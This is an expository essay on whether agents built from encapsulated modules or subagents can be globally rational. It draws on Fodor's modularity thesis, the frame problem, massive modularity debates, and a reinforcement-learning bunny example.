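# Can an agent made of modules be rational as a whole? Encapsulated knowledge, subagents with their own utilities, and global coherence

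## What a modular agent is, and three ways it can fail as a whole

A modular agent is a system that acts through several parts, none of which has all of the system's information or all of its goals. The human mind may be one, since many philosophers and psychologists hold that vision and language depend on special-purpose mechanisms. Engineers also build modular agents. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* describes a delivery robot in which one module keeps the robot stable for as long as it runs, while delivering coffee to a particular person is a separate task with its own planning horizon. Dividing the work this way reduces complexity because people can understand each module on its own. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system can be rational as a whole, partly because they ask different questions.

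### A bunny with two modules

In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) give the example of a bunny that lives on a five-by-five grid with a wolf and one piece of food. The bunny can move north, south, east or west. When it eats, new food appears elsewhere, and when the wolf catches it, it dies and starts again in another square. It has to learn how to behave by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error from numerical rewards. A program that learns the whole task in one piece must distinguish every combination of the three positions, which makes 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 states. Simpkins and Isbell split the task between two modules. FindFood takes in only the positions of the bunny and the food, and AvoidWolf takes in only the positions of the bunny and the wolf, so each has 625 states.

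FindFood and AvoidWolf are modules, parts of an agent that do one kind of work with limited access to the rest of the agent. This limit is called informational encapsulation. An encapsulated module can use only its inputs and its own store of information, not what the rest of the agent knows. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the idea central to the study of the mind. His *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) compares a module to a special-purpose computer with a private database that lacks at least some of what the agent can use in its other thinking. His evidence includes the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Viewers who measure the lines learn that they are equal but still see them as unequal, because the visual system does not use that knowledge. *Encapsulated Failures*, by the philosopher Zoe Jenkin, points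 out that encapsulation is a matter of degree. The language faculty regularly draws on both sight and hearing, whereas visual edge detection draws on little besides visual contrast.

Unlike a visual system, each of the bunny's modules has a goal. FindFood receives a reward of 1 when the bunny eats and loses 0.1 on every step without food. AvoidWolf loses 1 when the bunny meets the wolf and gains 0.1 on every step when it does not. Each module is therefore also a subagent, meaning a part that uses its own utility or reward function to make, propose or score choices. A part can be a module without being a subagent in this sense, as vision is, and two subagents could share all their information and still have different rewards.

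The bunny has only one body, so a component called the arbitrator must turn the two sets of scores into one move. It can add up the subagents' scores for each action, or it can hand control to one subagent at a time, as in Simpkins and Isbell's own design. The whole agent is the bunny, the system whose moves result from the modules and the arbitrator together.

### What rationality asks of the whole

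The usual standard for judging whether the bunny is rational comes from economics. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992), a survey for researchers in artificial intelligence, states it as a set of conditions on an agent's preferences. They must be complete, meaning that of any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. They must be transitive, so if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. And they must not conflict, so the agent cannot strictly prefer A to B while also ranking B at least as high as A. An agent that meets these conditions always has at least one best choice from a finite set of options. We can then describe its preferences by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options it prefers.

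Most choices have uncertain results, and for these the theory adds probabilities. The expected utility of an action $A$ is the utility of each possible outcome $S$, weighted by the probability that $A$ leads to it:

$$\hat U(A) = \sum_S p_A(S)\,U(S)$$

The agent should take the action for which this sum is largest. Simpkins and Isbell score the bunny as a whole on each step: 1 if it finds food, 0 if it meets the wolf, and 0.5 if neither happens. Suppose there is food one square to the east, but the wolf is close, so going there carries a 0.6 chance of meeting it and a 0.4 chance of getting the food. If we look only one step ahead, going east has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, while a safe step west has a utility of 0.5. The bunny should go west unless the chance of meeting the wolf falls below one half.

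An agent is coherent if its beliefs obey the axioms of probability and its preferences obey the axioms of rational choice. The traditional test for beliefs is the Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee it a loss. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives a formal version, in which a Dutch book exists when someone can choose stakes that make the agent's total payoff negative in every possible state of the world, even though each bet is fair according to the agent's own probabilities.

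This standard concerns which choices the agent makes and does not require it to calculate anything. Doyle gives the example of a traveller who copies a like-minded and better-informed companion. If the companion chooses well, so does the traveller, who may be perfectly rational without having thought much about it. Doyle calls such choices implicitly rational. The bunny is likewise rational if its moves are the best ones by the standard of the whole agent, even though neither of its modules represents the whole problem.

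### Three questions about the whole

There are still several ways for the bunny to fail, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A modular agent can fail to use what it knows. In the earlier example of the food to the east, AvoidWolf has the wolf's position, but FindFood doesn't represent the wolf at all, so it treats a step east as a certain meal. If the arbitrator gives control to FindFood, the bunny takes a 0.6 chance of death, even though it contains the information that should have stopped it. The bunny's beliefs are all true and consistent, but FindFood has no access to the one it needs. Jenkin describes a human case with the same structure. You know that your friend is frowning because she has a headache, yet when you glance at her you automatically believe that she is angry, because the system that reads emotions from faces has no access to what you know about the headache.

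The parts' beliefs can also be inconsistent with each other. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studies agents assembled from several language models and gives an example about an election. One component puts the probability of a Republican win at 0.6, and another puts the probability of a Democratic win at 0.6. Either number is reasonable alone, but only one side can win, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. A bookmaker could sell the system a ticket for each result at 60 cents, each paying a dollar if that side wins. The system would pay $1.20 and get back a dollar at most. It is therefore open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, even though neither component is by itself.

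Then there is the question of whether the parts' choices serve the whole. Suppose that FindFood scores east at 0.9, north at 0.8 and west at 0.1, and that AvoidWolf scores east at 0.1, north at 0.8 and west at 0.9. FindFood's favourite is east and AvoidWolf's is west. An arbitrator that receives only the two favourites has to pick one of them, and either has a combined score of 1.0. North has a combined score of 1.6, and it never comes up. Each module has chosen correctly by its own reward, and the bunny still makes a poor move. This is one attraction of the design that Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose, in which every subagent reports a score for every action and the arbitrator takes the action with the highest total. (Adding the scores presupposes that a point from one module is worth the same as a point from the other, which is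 a large assumption.)

Fixing one of these failures need not fix the others. If both modules have the full map, FindFood can take the wolf into account, but its reward is still for food alone, so it may still score the dangerous step too highly for the good of the whole bunny. The modules might also assign probabilities to the wolf's next move that cannot both be right, if they have learned from different experience. Conversely, two modules with entirely separate subject matters cannot contradict each other, but this doesn't give FindFood the wolf's position. Jenkin explicitly draws part of this distinction by treating the requirement that a belief respond to the agent's reasons separately from the requirement that beliefs cohere.

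### Doyle's dilemma

Doyle's survey describes the difficulty behind all three questions. In discussing agents whose beliefs seem to vary with their situation, Doyle observes that the problem becomes acute when knowledge is spread over different subagents or perspectives. There is then usually no unique way to define the system's overall state, because the subsystems may contain conflicting information or, as in a network of computers, there may be no single moment at which one could take a reading from all of them. It is then unclear what the whole agent believes, and therefore what it would mean for the whole agent to be rational.

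The standard theory could be applied to a modular agent by requiring all the subsystems to have mutually consistent and coordinated beliefs, which would give the agent a consistent set of global beliefs. But designers distribute knowledge so that the agent doesn't have to consider everything that might be relevant at every step, and Doyle finds it hard to imagine how to secure any degree of global consistency without undercutting that purpose. The agent loses the savings from being divided if its parts have to check with one another, but without those checks nothing guarantees that the parts form a rational whole.

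The bunny example shows how much storage the checking can require. A learner of this kind keeps a table with one score for each combination of a state and an option. With 625 states and four moves, each module needs 2,500 entries, or 5,000 for the two. An arbitrator that learns which module to put in charge needs its own table. If it has to take in the complete situation, as Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge it may, it must cover all 15,625 states, and with two modules to choose between it needs 31,250 entries. That is half of the 62,500 that an undivided learner would need, so dividing the agent still saves entries, but the arbitrator's table is more than six times the size of the two modules' tables combined. A designer can shrink it by giving the arbitrator a simplified view of the world too, but that view may leave out information needed to coordinate the modules.

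Doyle allows for one exception. Sometimes the parts can coordinate by using their shared environment as a common store of information, an idea he takes from Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling's work on robots that respond directly to their surroundings. The bunny's modules do this a little. Both observe the bunny's position, so when AvoidWolf moves it two squares west, FindFood plans its next route from the new square without needing a message from AvoidWolf. Doyle adds that this may not always be possible or successful. The environment can coordinate the modules only on what each of them can observe, and FindFood cannot observe the wolf. After every retreat, FindFood gives its highest score to the step back towards the food, so if the two modules simply took turns, the bunny could move back and forth until the wolf arrived.

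The dilemma is a challenge rather than a proof. Doyle writes that the theory "would seem to require" consistency among the parts, but his survey offers two reasons to doubt that the requirement is so strict. First, if rationality concerns choices and not calculations, a designer might coordinate the parts in advance and leave the finished agent with nothing to check. Second, an agent may be right to leave an inconsistency alone when finding and removing it would take too long. How much either reason weakens the requirement depends on which of the three failures is at issue.

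### Who gives which answer

One question is whether a modular agent can use what it knows. Fodor holds that perception is encapsulated but that thinking cannot be, because anything a person knows may bear on what to believe next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out the opposing view of Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers, who hold that the whole mind is modular, including thinking. Carruthers defends this view by requiring only that a module lack access to some of the information outside it. Doyle thinks that an agent short of time can be right to flip a coin instead of working out the best option. The literature on bounded optimality, which means running the program that does best among those the agent's hardware can run, takes this idea much further. Jenkin holds that a belief formed without considering a reason stored elsewhere in the mind is almost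 always irrational to some degree, but less so the more encapsulated the system that produced it.

According to Jenkin, some philosophers, including Donald Davidson and Robert Stalnaker, require beliefs to be coherent across the whole mind. She says others, including Christopher Cherniak, Seth Yalcin, and Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, require coherence only within a fragment, a store of beliefs that guides the agent in some situations and cannot be reached in others. Suppose each component answers its own share of the questions. Kotawala proves that coherent components then guarantee a coherent whole only if no logical constraint links one component's answers to another's.

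Russell and Zimdars show that the parts' choices can serve the whole, provided that each subagent learns from what the whole agent actually does and the arbitrator maximises the sum of the subagents' scores. Sooraj Bhat, Isbell and Michael Mateas reached a less encouraging result, that with three or more actions to choose from, no arbitrator can satisfy every condition one would reasonably impose on it. Simpkins and Isbell later responded to this result by giving the arbitrator its own reward function. Doyle raises the possibility that some agents have no overall utility function to serve, because their values may not all fit on a single scale.

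## Fodor's case that an encapsulated mind cannot be fully rational

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that perception is encapsulated and thinking is not, and called encapsulation perhaps the most important aspect of modularity. He extended the argument in "Modules, Frames, Fridgeons, Sleeping Dogs, and the Music of the Spheres" (1987) and *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). In the latter, he concluded that the standard computational theory of the mind cannot explain the most important part of thinking.

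### Why perception does not use everything a person knows

Fodor introduces encapsulation with a reflex. If an old friend whom you trust jabs a finger towards your eyes, you blink, because the blink reflex has no access to your opinion of the friend. No inference comes between the stimulus and the blink. Seeing, however, requires inference, because the pattern of light on the retina fits many arrangements of objects and the visual system has to add information to arrive at one of them.

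Psychologists such as Jerome Bruner took this to show that perception is continuous with thinking. Fodor agrees that perception involves inference but denies that it therefore draws on everything the perceiver believes, since the premises may come from a small store of information within the perceptual system. Vision must use some background knowledge to make inferences, but the Müller-Lyer illusion is evidence that it can't use all of it, because the lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Wanting them to look equal doesn't help either, so vision is also cut off from some of the perceiver's wishes. Fodor thinks this is good design because "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals."

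Encapsulation can also make a system faster, since it has less to search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two measurements from Fodor's 1983 book. People who repeat speech aloud as they hear it run only about 250 milliseconds behind the speaker, roughly the length of a syllable. People who had to match briefly shown pictures to a description were right 70 per cent of the time when each picture lasted 125 milliseconds, and 96 per cent of the time at 167 milliseconds. These figures show that perception is fast, which fits the idea that encapsulation speeds it up, but they don't test that idea. Fodor adds that a fast system can tolerate some false alarms, because a needless fright harms an animal much less than a missed predator.

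Some evidence suggests that perception is less encapsulated than this. In 1970 the psychologists Richard and Roslyn Warren covered the first sound of a word so that listeners got only "-eel". When the sentence went on to mention an axle, listeners heard "wheel", and when it mentioned an orange, they heard "peel". Fodor sets strict conditions for a counterexample. The information must come from outside the module, it must affect what people perceive and not just what they later judge they heard, and it must act on the usual system, not a backup that guesses when the signal is bad. A word with a missing sound may well fail the last condition. Mark Seidenberg, a psychologist who shares Fodor's view of language, nevertheless warns that a defender could explain away any awkward effect of context on word recognition by placing the information inside the module.

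Fodor's case against a wholly encapsulated mind does not depend on which processes turn out to be encapsulated, because it concerns what an encapsulated process could achieve.

### What good reasoning requires

People who measure the Müller-Lyer lines come to believe the measurement, so some process in them must have access to both the measurement and the output of vision. Fodor uses the term "central systems" for the systems that determine what a person believes. He models them on science, which he regards as the same activity on a larger scale.

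Scientific reasoning is isotropic, by which Fodor means that the facts bearing on a hypothesis may come from anywhere in what the scientist already knows. He writes that "in principle, our botany constrains our astronomy", and imagines a fact about photosynthesis in algae that turns out to matter to a hypothesis in astrophysics. There are real cases too. In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the sun had probably not shone for as long as Charles Darwin's account of evolution seemed to need. A theory about living things was in trouble because of a calculation about the sun. (Kelvin's figure was much too low, since nobody yet knew that nuclear reactions power the sun, but he was right that the two subjects bore on each other.)

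Fodor also calls scientific reasoning Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because how well supported a hypothesis is depends on properties of the whole body of belief. Suppose two astrophysical theories make the same predictions about algae and about everything else anyone can think to test. Scientists may still have good reason to prefer one of them, because it is simpler or lets them keep more of what they already accept. To judge this, they have to look at how each theory fits with the rest of what they believe.

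We can now set out the argument in steps.

1. An encapsulated process cannot reach some of the information that the agent has.
2. Fixing beliefs well is isotropic, since any belief that the agent holds may turn out to bear on the question.
3. Fixing beliefs well is also Quinean, since the best answer may depend on how it fits with the agent's beliefs as a whole.
4. An encapsulated process cannot be isotropic, because the belief that matters may lie outside its store. It cannot be Quinean, because it has access to only part of the system.
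5. An agent made only of encapsulated processes will therefore sometimes settle a question without relevant knowledge that it has.
6. People do often bring distant knowledge to bear on a question, so the human mind is not made only of encapsulated processes.

Step 5 moves from single processes to an agent made of them, but what is true of the processes is not automatically true of the agent. Defenders of a wholly modular mind reply that limited processes may do together what none can do alone.

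### How strong the claim is

Fodor's wording in the précis is more careful than the common summary of his view, that modular agents are inherently irrational. He calls perceptual processes "stupid in one of the ways that reflexes are", meaning that their access to information is limited, and he thinks this stupidity is useful. He also writes that encapsulation "is not the cognitive policy that one wants to pursue in the long run", because the world's deeper regularities don't show in a snapshot. This would be a problem for a creature that had only encapsulated systems, but in his picture of the mind, slower central systems correct and combine what the perceptual systems deliver. It isn't irrational to see the two lines as unequal, as long as one can still come to believe that they are equal.

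The 1987 essay sets a more demanding standard. Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, quote its description of central thinking as bringing to bear "a nonarbitrary sample of the available and relevant evidence". They take Fodor to be describing ideal rationality, which also requires that confidence in any one hypothesis respond to confidence in all the others. A module falls short of this ideal by definition, and so does a mind made only of modules, unless the modules can make up for one another's gaps. But a mind can fall short by a little or a lot, and we wouldn't normally call someone irrational for weighing only nine of the ten relevant facts.

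Fodor gave reasons to expect that a mind made only of modules would work badly, but he did not prove that it must. In a commentary published with the précis, the psychologist Howard Gardner suggested that modules could cooperate without a supervisor, much as people manage to work together without a conductor. Fodor replied that there are probably no special modules for most of the things people can do, such as mowing lawns. He added that coordination is hard and usually takes foresight, a weighing of gains and losses, and attention to feedback. He did not believe that "an unmonitored, preestablished harmony of the modules" would provide these.

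Fodor's claim is also a matter of degree. When he calls a system modular, he always means "to some interesting extent", and a partly encapsulated system should miss less of the relevant information than a completely encapsulated one. He also doesn't think that actual people are fully rational. He told Morton, one of his critics, that he too had to live with selective memory, contradictory beliefs and irrationality. He argues that encapsulation keeps an agent from being fully rational, not that a modular agent must reason badly most of the time.

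### The frame problem

If thinking can draw on anything a person knows, something has to pick out the few beliefs that matter on a given occasion. Fodor calls this the frame problem, a term he borrowed from artificial intelligence and used more broadly.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original problem in 1969, when they wanted a robot to work out the results of its actions by logic. Dietrich and Fields give the example of a robot that moves a toy block. It should infer that the block, its arm and its hand have changed position. It should not have to infer that the room is still the same colour or that its hand still has the same number of fingers. In ordinary logic, however, the robot can't conclude that the room's colour is unchanged unless someone has written down that moving a block doesn't change it. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, a designer might have to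 write nearly 100,000 statements about what does not change. Logicians have since found workable ways to avoid writing them all.

Fodor asks the wider question of how a robot that has begun a course of action can determine which of its beliefs to re-examine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, this question is at first sight only loosely related to the logicians' problem, since it doesn't concern formal logic or, in particular, the things that an action leaves unchanged. A solution to the logicians' problem therefore need not answer Fodor's question. By 1987, Dietrich and Fields report, he was equating the frame problem with "the problem of how the cognitive mind works".

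One answer is for the robot to assume that everything stays as it was unless it has some reason to think otherwise. Fodor's 1987 essay challenges this with a deliberately silly example, in which every particle is a "fridgeon" for as long as Fodor's refrigerator is switched on. Switching it on turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, so one small action changes an enormous number of facts. Nobody would want a robot to keep track of them. But the assumption that most facts stay the same is safe only for a sensible list of facts, and a designer who draws up that list has already done the hard part for the robot by deciding which properties matter.

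### Why Fodor thought that computation could not explain thinking

In the 1980s Fodor's pessimism rested mostly on the record of cognitive science. He thought researchers had learned a good deal about vision and language but almost nothing about thought. They can study an encapsulated system by itself because what happens inside it depends on little else, but they can't isolate a process that may draw on anything. Philosophers had also failed to produce a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a scientific hypothesis, which he took to be the same problem. Fodor wrote that if thinking isn't modular, we should receive the news "with considerable gloom".

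A lack of progress is weak evidence that progress is impossible. The psychologist Sam Glucksberg answered that researchers had come to understand memory much better over the previous century, although memory is not a set of encapsulated modules. Fodor replied that they had learned memory is isotropic and Quinean but had no idea how it comes to have those properties.

By 2000 Fodor had an argument from the nature of computation. He held that thinking is computation on mental representations structured like sentences, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains. A computer manipulates such representations according to their form, which does not depend on the sentences around them. But many of the properties that matter in reasoning do depend on a person's other thoughts. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, Fodor gives the example that the thought that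 there will be no wind tomorrow badly complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there. The sentence is the same in both cases, so its form alone cannot determine how much it complicates a plan.

A computer could process the sentence together with the rest of the plan. But Fodor thought that in hard cases the rest of the plan isn't enough, and the computer would have to take in, at each step, everything the person believes, which no real mind could do. He concluded that computation may explain what happens in modules but fails as a general theory of how the mind works. The argument depends heavily on those hard cases. If a small, well-chosen part of a person's beliefs is nearly always enough, a program could compute the effect of the missing wind without taking in the rest.

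Dietrich and Fields take Fodor's conclusion further than he wanted to. They argue that no computer could be isotropic and Quinean in his sense, because it would have to select its evidence non-arbitrarily, and people can rarely tell what is relevant until afterwards. Since a computer can simulate any physical system, they add, no physical system could have these properties either, including the human brain. They conclude that cognitive scientists should stop measuring intelligence by how close it comes to ideal rationality. In their view, humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees because humans can solve problems that are quite new to them.

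This is a serious difficulty for Fodor if "nonarbitrary" means that the reasoner must know in advance exactly what is relevant. But the word can also mean only that the choice of what to consider isn't random. A doctor who asks a feverish patient about recent travel has a reason for the question, even if the answer turns out to be useless. On this weaker reading, a brain can meet Fodor's description, and the impossibility proof fails. But a computer with good rules for choosing what to look at could perhaps meet it too, and Fodor would then lose part of his reason for thinking that computation cannot explain thought.

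### Whether science is a fair model of one person's thinking

Fodor's evidence that thinking is isotropic and Quinean comes largely from science. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects in *So How Does the Mind Work* that Fodor credits a single mind with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. Human common sense is much less impressive, so the gap between what people can do and what computational models can do may be an illusion.

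The objection is stronger against Fodor's grander examples than against ordinary cases. Connecting the heat of the sun with the origin of species took published work in several subjects and years of argument among people who knew different things. But a sailor who hears that the wind will drop changes plans within seconds, without help from a scientific community, and may go on to think of the dinner booked in Chicago, the price of a train ticket and the friend who gets seasick. Everyday thinking also seems able to range across subjects, though this doesn't show that it does so as freely as science.

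Fodor's comparison with science also suggests, though he did not intend it, that an agent can be rational as a whole when its parts are limited. Botanists and astronomers may know almost nothing of each other's subjects, yet the scientific community can still discover that one bears on the other. If science is isotropic, it is so even though each scientist has only a small part of the knowledge. This doesn't support strict encapsulation, however, because a botanist can read an astronomy paper or call its author, whereas FindFood has no comparable way to get information about the wolf.

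### Whether a reasoner must consult whatever may be relevant

Clark Glymour, a philosopher of science who also commented on Fodor's précis, could not tell what Fodor meant by "in principle". He argued that if good reasoning required a person to consider every belief individually, nobody would have reasoned well. Astrophysicists never cite botanical facts except as a joke, Glymour wrote, and he challenged Fodor to find a sane twentieth-century paper that addressed whether the two subjects were consistent. In his view, people begin with general methods and learn to apply them within special subjects, which then become largely encapsulated from one another. People can undo this encapsulation when they discover a conflict between subjects, as happened with the age of the sun.

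Glymour also explained how local checks can secure some of the global virtues Fodor had in mind. Two theories that share no vocabulary cannot contradict each other, and subjects that connect often do so through a few known points. If a new theory of particles agrees with quantum theory, and quantum theory agrees with organic chemistry, nobody needs to compare the new theory with organic chemistry directly. He thought simplicity works the same way, since astrophysics can make botany less simple only if botanists have to accept some new conclusion because of it. The philosopher Georges Rey similarly proposed that a mind might use local properties of beliefs as stand-ins for global ones.

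Fodor accepted that nobody goes through their beliefs one at a time. The beliefs must somehow "make their presence felt without each standing up and being counted", and he did not know how. But he thought Glymour's checkpoints brought the frame problem back, because someone has to choose which routes between theories to check and which theory should give way when two together conflict with the evidence. Rey had conceded that good stand-ins would be hard to find, and Fodor remarked that Rey's optimism sounded much like his own pessimism.

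Fodor and Glymour also disagreed about what a theory of reasoning should explain. The psychologist Jerome Kagan had pointed out that people are often short-sighted when they solve problems. Fodor granted that nobody uses everything they know with perfect generality and efficiency, but he thought a theory of thinking should set such lapses aside, because it is easy to build a stupid machine and hard to build a clever one. He suspected Glymour of believing that a list of the rough rules people use to narrow their search would leave nothing to explain. On that view, an agent with well-chosen limits may be doing everything there is to good reasoning. If Fodor is right, the rules are shortcuts towards a further standard, and an agent could follow them perfectly and still fall short of it. Neither had an argument that would settle this, and Fodor said it might take a couple of hundred years to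 find out.

Fodor's case against encapsulation needs only the premise that nobody can list in advance all the beliefs that will ever matter to a question, which is weaker than the premise that a good reasoner consults everything. If that weaker premise is true, a permanent barrier will shut out a relevant belief in some possible situations. It doesn't follow that these situations are common or serious, and an agent with little time may do better to miss a few relevant beliefs than to search more widely.

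How much encapsulation limits rationality also depends on whether it is permanent. The psychologist Barry Schwartz suggested that central thinking is global in principle but surely not in practice, because repetition can turn parts of it into something like modules. Fodor largely agreed, but he thought that such habits differ from real modules. Experienced drivers handle a car automatically and take deliberate control when there seems to be snow on the road. Listeners cannot suspend their analysis of speech sounds in this way and can at most pay closer attention. A habit that people can suspend is a much smaller obstacle to using what they know. But the driver must first notice that the snow matters, and may do so through something other than the driving habit.

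## The reply that a mind made only of modules can still reason flexibly

Defenders of massive modularity, the thesis that reasoning and decision-making are modular as well as perception, reply to Fodor that a mind made of limited processes can do what no single process can. The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed the thesis in 1994. His *In Defense of Massive Modularity* describes it as the extremist claim that the mind is "modular through and through", with some modules no bigger than a single concept. He notes that in psychologists' diagrams of the mind, each box does a limited job with limited information, and no single box does the thinking. An optimist would say that the whole network thinks, and that it has all the information even though no box does. Fodor argued that this cannot work, and Sperber replies that Fodor overlooked a possibility.

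### What the defenders mean by a module

Sperber's modules are encapsulated. He distinguishes a module's inputs, the representations it processes, from its database, the information it can consult while processing them. For example, a word-recognition module takes in speech sounds and consults a mental dictionary. Sperber cannot think of a plausible mental device that consults everything a person knows.

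According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Carruthers requires only wide-scope encapsulation, in which a system can draw on some outside information but not all of it. He calls Fodor's stricter kind narrow-scope. A system that looks up a few facts in general memory could qualify as encapsulated in the wide-scope sense. In *Moderately massive modularity*, Carruthers also describes the mind as "massively, but by no means wholly, modular".

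Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, drop the requirement that modules be encapsulated. They define a module as a mechanism that natural selection has specialised for some function and that accepts only inputs of a certain form. They compare some modules to an internet search engine, which can access the entire web but does one specialised thing with it.

Fodor could accept that the mind contains any number of search engines without changing his view, because he was arguing that thinking isn't encapsulated, and a search engine isn't either. The dispute is therefore partly about what the word "module" means, but all three accounts still have to explain how a whole agent combines information that its parts handle separately.

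### The argument from tractability

Carruthers's main reason for believing in massive modularity concerns tractability. A process is tractable if it can finish with the time, energy and memory available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument roughly as follows.

1. The mind works by computation.
2. Every computation it performs must be tractable.
3. Only a system that lacks access to some of the information outside it can compute tractably.
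4. The mind therefore consists entirely of systems with restricted access.
5. So the mind is probably modular throughout.

Fodor and Carruthers agree that if thinking is computation, it has to be modular. Fodor gave up the computational theory of thinking, but Carruthers regards it as the best hope of understanding how a brain can think, so he concludes that thinking must be modular.

The third step is the weak point. The philosopher Richard Samuels objects that a tractable process must avoid *using* all the information, but can still have access to all of it. For example, a reader with access to every page of an alphabetical directory of a million people can find any name in about 20 comparisons by repeatedly opening the remaining pages in the middle. Carruthers came to accept much of this. Psychologists describe another way to keep a search short, which is to use simple heuristics, rules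 of thumb that reach a decision from very little information. In *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity*, Carruthers (2008) concedes that their work undermines one of the main arguments for massive modularity as philosophers usually understand it, and he responds by revising the notion of a module.

Restricting a process's access to information may not even make it fast. Brooke-Wilson (2023), in *How Is Perception Tractable?*, argues that there is no compelling reason to think encapsulation explains the speed of perception, because perception involves much deeper computational difficulties than the time it takes to look things up. Even a module with only 100 yes-or-no beliefs would have to check about 10³⁰ combinations if it tested their consistency by trying every combination of true and false. It would need a faster method, which might also work on a larger store of beliefs.

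This weakens the case for both massive modularity and the pessimistic view of modular agents. If thinking can be fast without permanent barriers between its parts, a designer who wants a fast agent has less reason to build them in. The fifth step also has a gap, because a system could have restricted access without being a module in any other sense. None of this shows that the mind isn't modular, and the defenders' proposals for how modules could work together don't depend on the tractability argument.

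### Competition for energy

Fodor thought of a module as something like a reflex that runs whenever it receives a suitable input. Sperber (2005), in *Modularity and Relevance*, denies this. He imagines lecturing in London and recognising his Paris dentist in the second row only towards the end, although the man's face has been in plain view all along. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half of the people monitoring a basketball game on a screen failed to notice a gorilla walking among the players and thumping its chest. The input was there, but the process that would have recognised it did not finish. Sperber concludes that modules compete for the brain's limited energy.

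A simple animal can settle the competition by a fixed order of priority. When a frog sees a fly and a predator together, its escape module overrides its feeding module, and the bunny could let AvoidWolf override FindFood in the same way. In a human mind, according to Sperber, a great many modules have inputs waiting at every moment, and no fixed order would suit every situation. Energy should go to the most relevant inputs. He and the linguist Deirdre Wilson define relevance by what new information adds to a context. Let $I(X)$ be the conclusions that some procedure of inference draws from a set of premises $X$. A piece of information $P$ is relevant in a context $C$ if

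$$I(P \cup C) \neq I(P) \cup I(C)$$

that is, if the two together lead to conclusions different from those they yield separately. Suppose that a traveller believes that a strike would stop the trains and that without trains she would have to drive. The news that there is a strike is relevant, because it tells her both that the trains have stopped and that she must drive. The news that it is Tuesday adds nothing. Relevance comes in degrees, increasing with the benefit of the conclusions and decreasing with the effort of reaching them. "You have flu" is more relevant to a patient than "you have a disease spelled with the sixth, twelfth and twenty-first letters of the alphabet".

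If the brain had to calculate the relevance of every input before choosing one, it would face Fodor's problem again. Sperber proposes that the brain directs energy without calculating relevance, much as muscles receive roughly the blood they need without anybody working out the amount. He suggests that patterns of chemical or electrical activity steer the energy. If two lines of thought take the same effort, more energy flows to the one that is producing more new conclusions, or whose output is rising while the other's falls.

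He illustrates the result with a person who wakes to see a wet street. She would normally infer that it has been raining, but not if she remembers that the street is washed on the first of every month and that today is the first. The date and the wet street both activate her belief about street-washing, which makes the process that uses it more likely to get enough energy to run, so no supervisor has to decide that the belief is relevant.

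In this account, modules affect one another in two ways. Some take the outputs of others as inputs, and active modules raise or lower the activity of those connected to them. No module can search another's database, so the modules remain encapsulated in Fodor's sense. The system's flexibility comes from changes in which modules run.

Sperber admits that the view is vague and speculative and still needs a formal model. It weakens Fodor's claim that a system of local processes *cannot* be sensitive to context, but leaves open whether such a system could be sensitive enough. The sleeper's inference improves only if the belief about street-washing becomes active, and the proposed signals track what a line of thought is yielding or has begun to yield. An inquiry that takes a long time to produce anything would tend to lose its energy to something easier. Sperber can accept this for individuals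 because, like Pinker, he credits the achievements of science to many people over generations.

### Rehearsed actions and inner speech

In *Practical reasoning in a modular mind*, Carruthers relies less on competition and more on feeding the output of some modules back to the others. He begins with a very simple module for deciding what to do. It takes the animal's strongest desire, say for water, and searches for a belief about what would satisfy it. Suppose it finds the belief that the animal can drink if it is at the river. The animal isn't there, so the module searches for a way to get there and finds that a certain path leads to the river. That path is in front of the animal, so the animal sets off. If the chain of conditions grows beyond some fixed length, the module drops that desire and tries the next strongest.

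Almost any belief could enter this module, since almost anything might be a means to something the animal wants. But the module can do very little with a belief except link it into such a chain. Carruthers considers it encapsulated because its processing is so limited. By Fodor's definition it is not, because it calls up beliefs from memory and from other modules in the course of its work. (If everything a system called up counted as an input, every system would be encapsulated.)

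The next addition is mental rehearsal. Before acting, the animal imagines the action, and its other modules process the imagined scene as they would a perceived one. Carruthers describes a low-ranking chimpanzee who knows where food is hidden and expects a dominant one to follow her and take it. She walks the other way and starts digging. When the dominant chimpanzee pushes her aside to dig there himself, she doubles back and eats the food. Carruthers argues that she must have predicted what the other chimpanzee would do in order to plan this. Rehearsal would help the bunny too. If it imagined the step east that FindFood scores highest, AvoidWolf could score that step before the bunny took it. FindFood would still have no information about the wolf, but the bunny would act on the information in AvoidWolf.

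In this arrangement, only the imagined scene and the modules' responses to it cross module boundaries. The modules that evaluate the scene each use their own database, so they can stay encapsulated in Fodor's sense. But rehearsal can evaluate only the actions that the agent thinks of.

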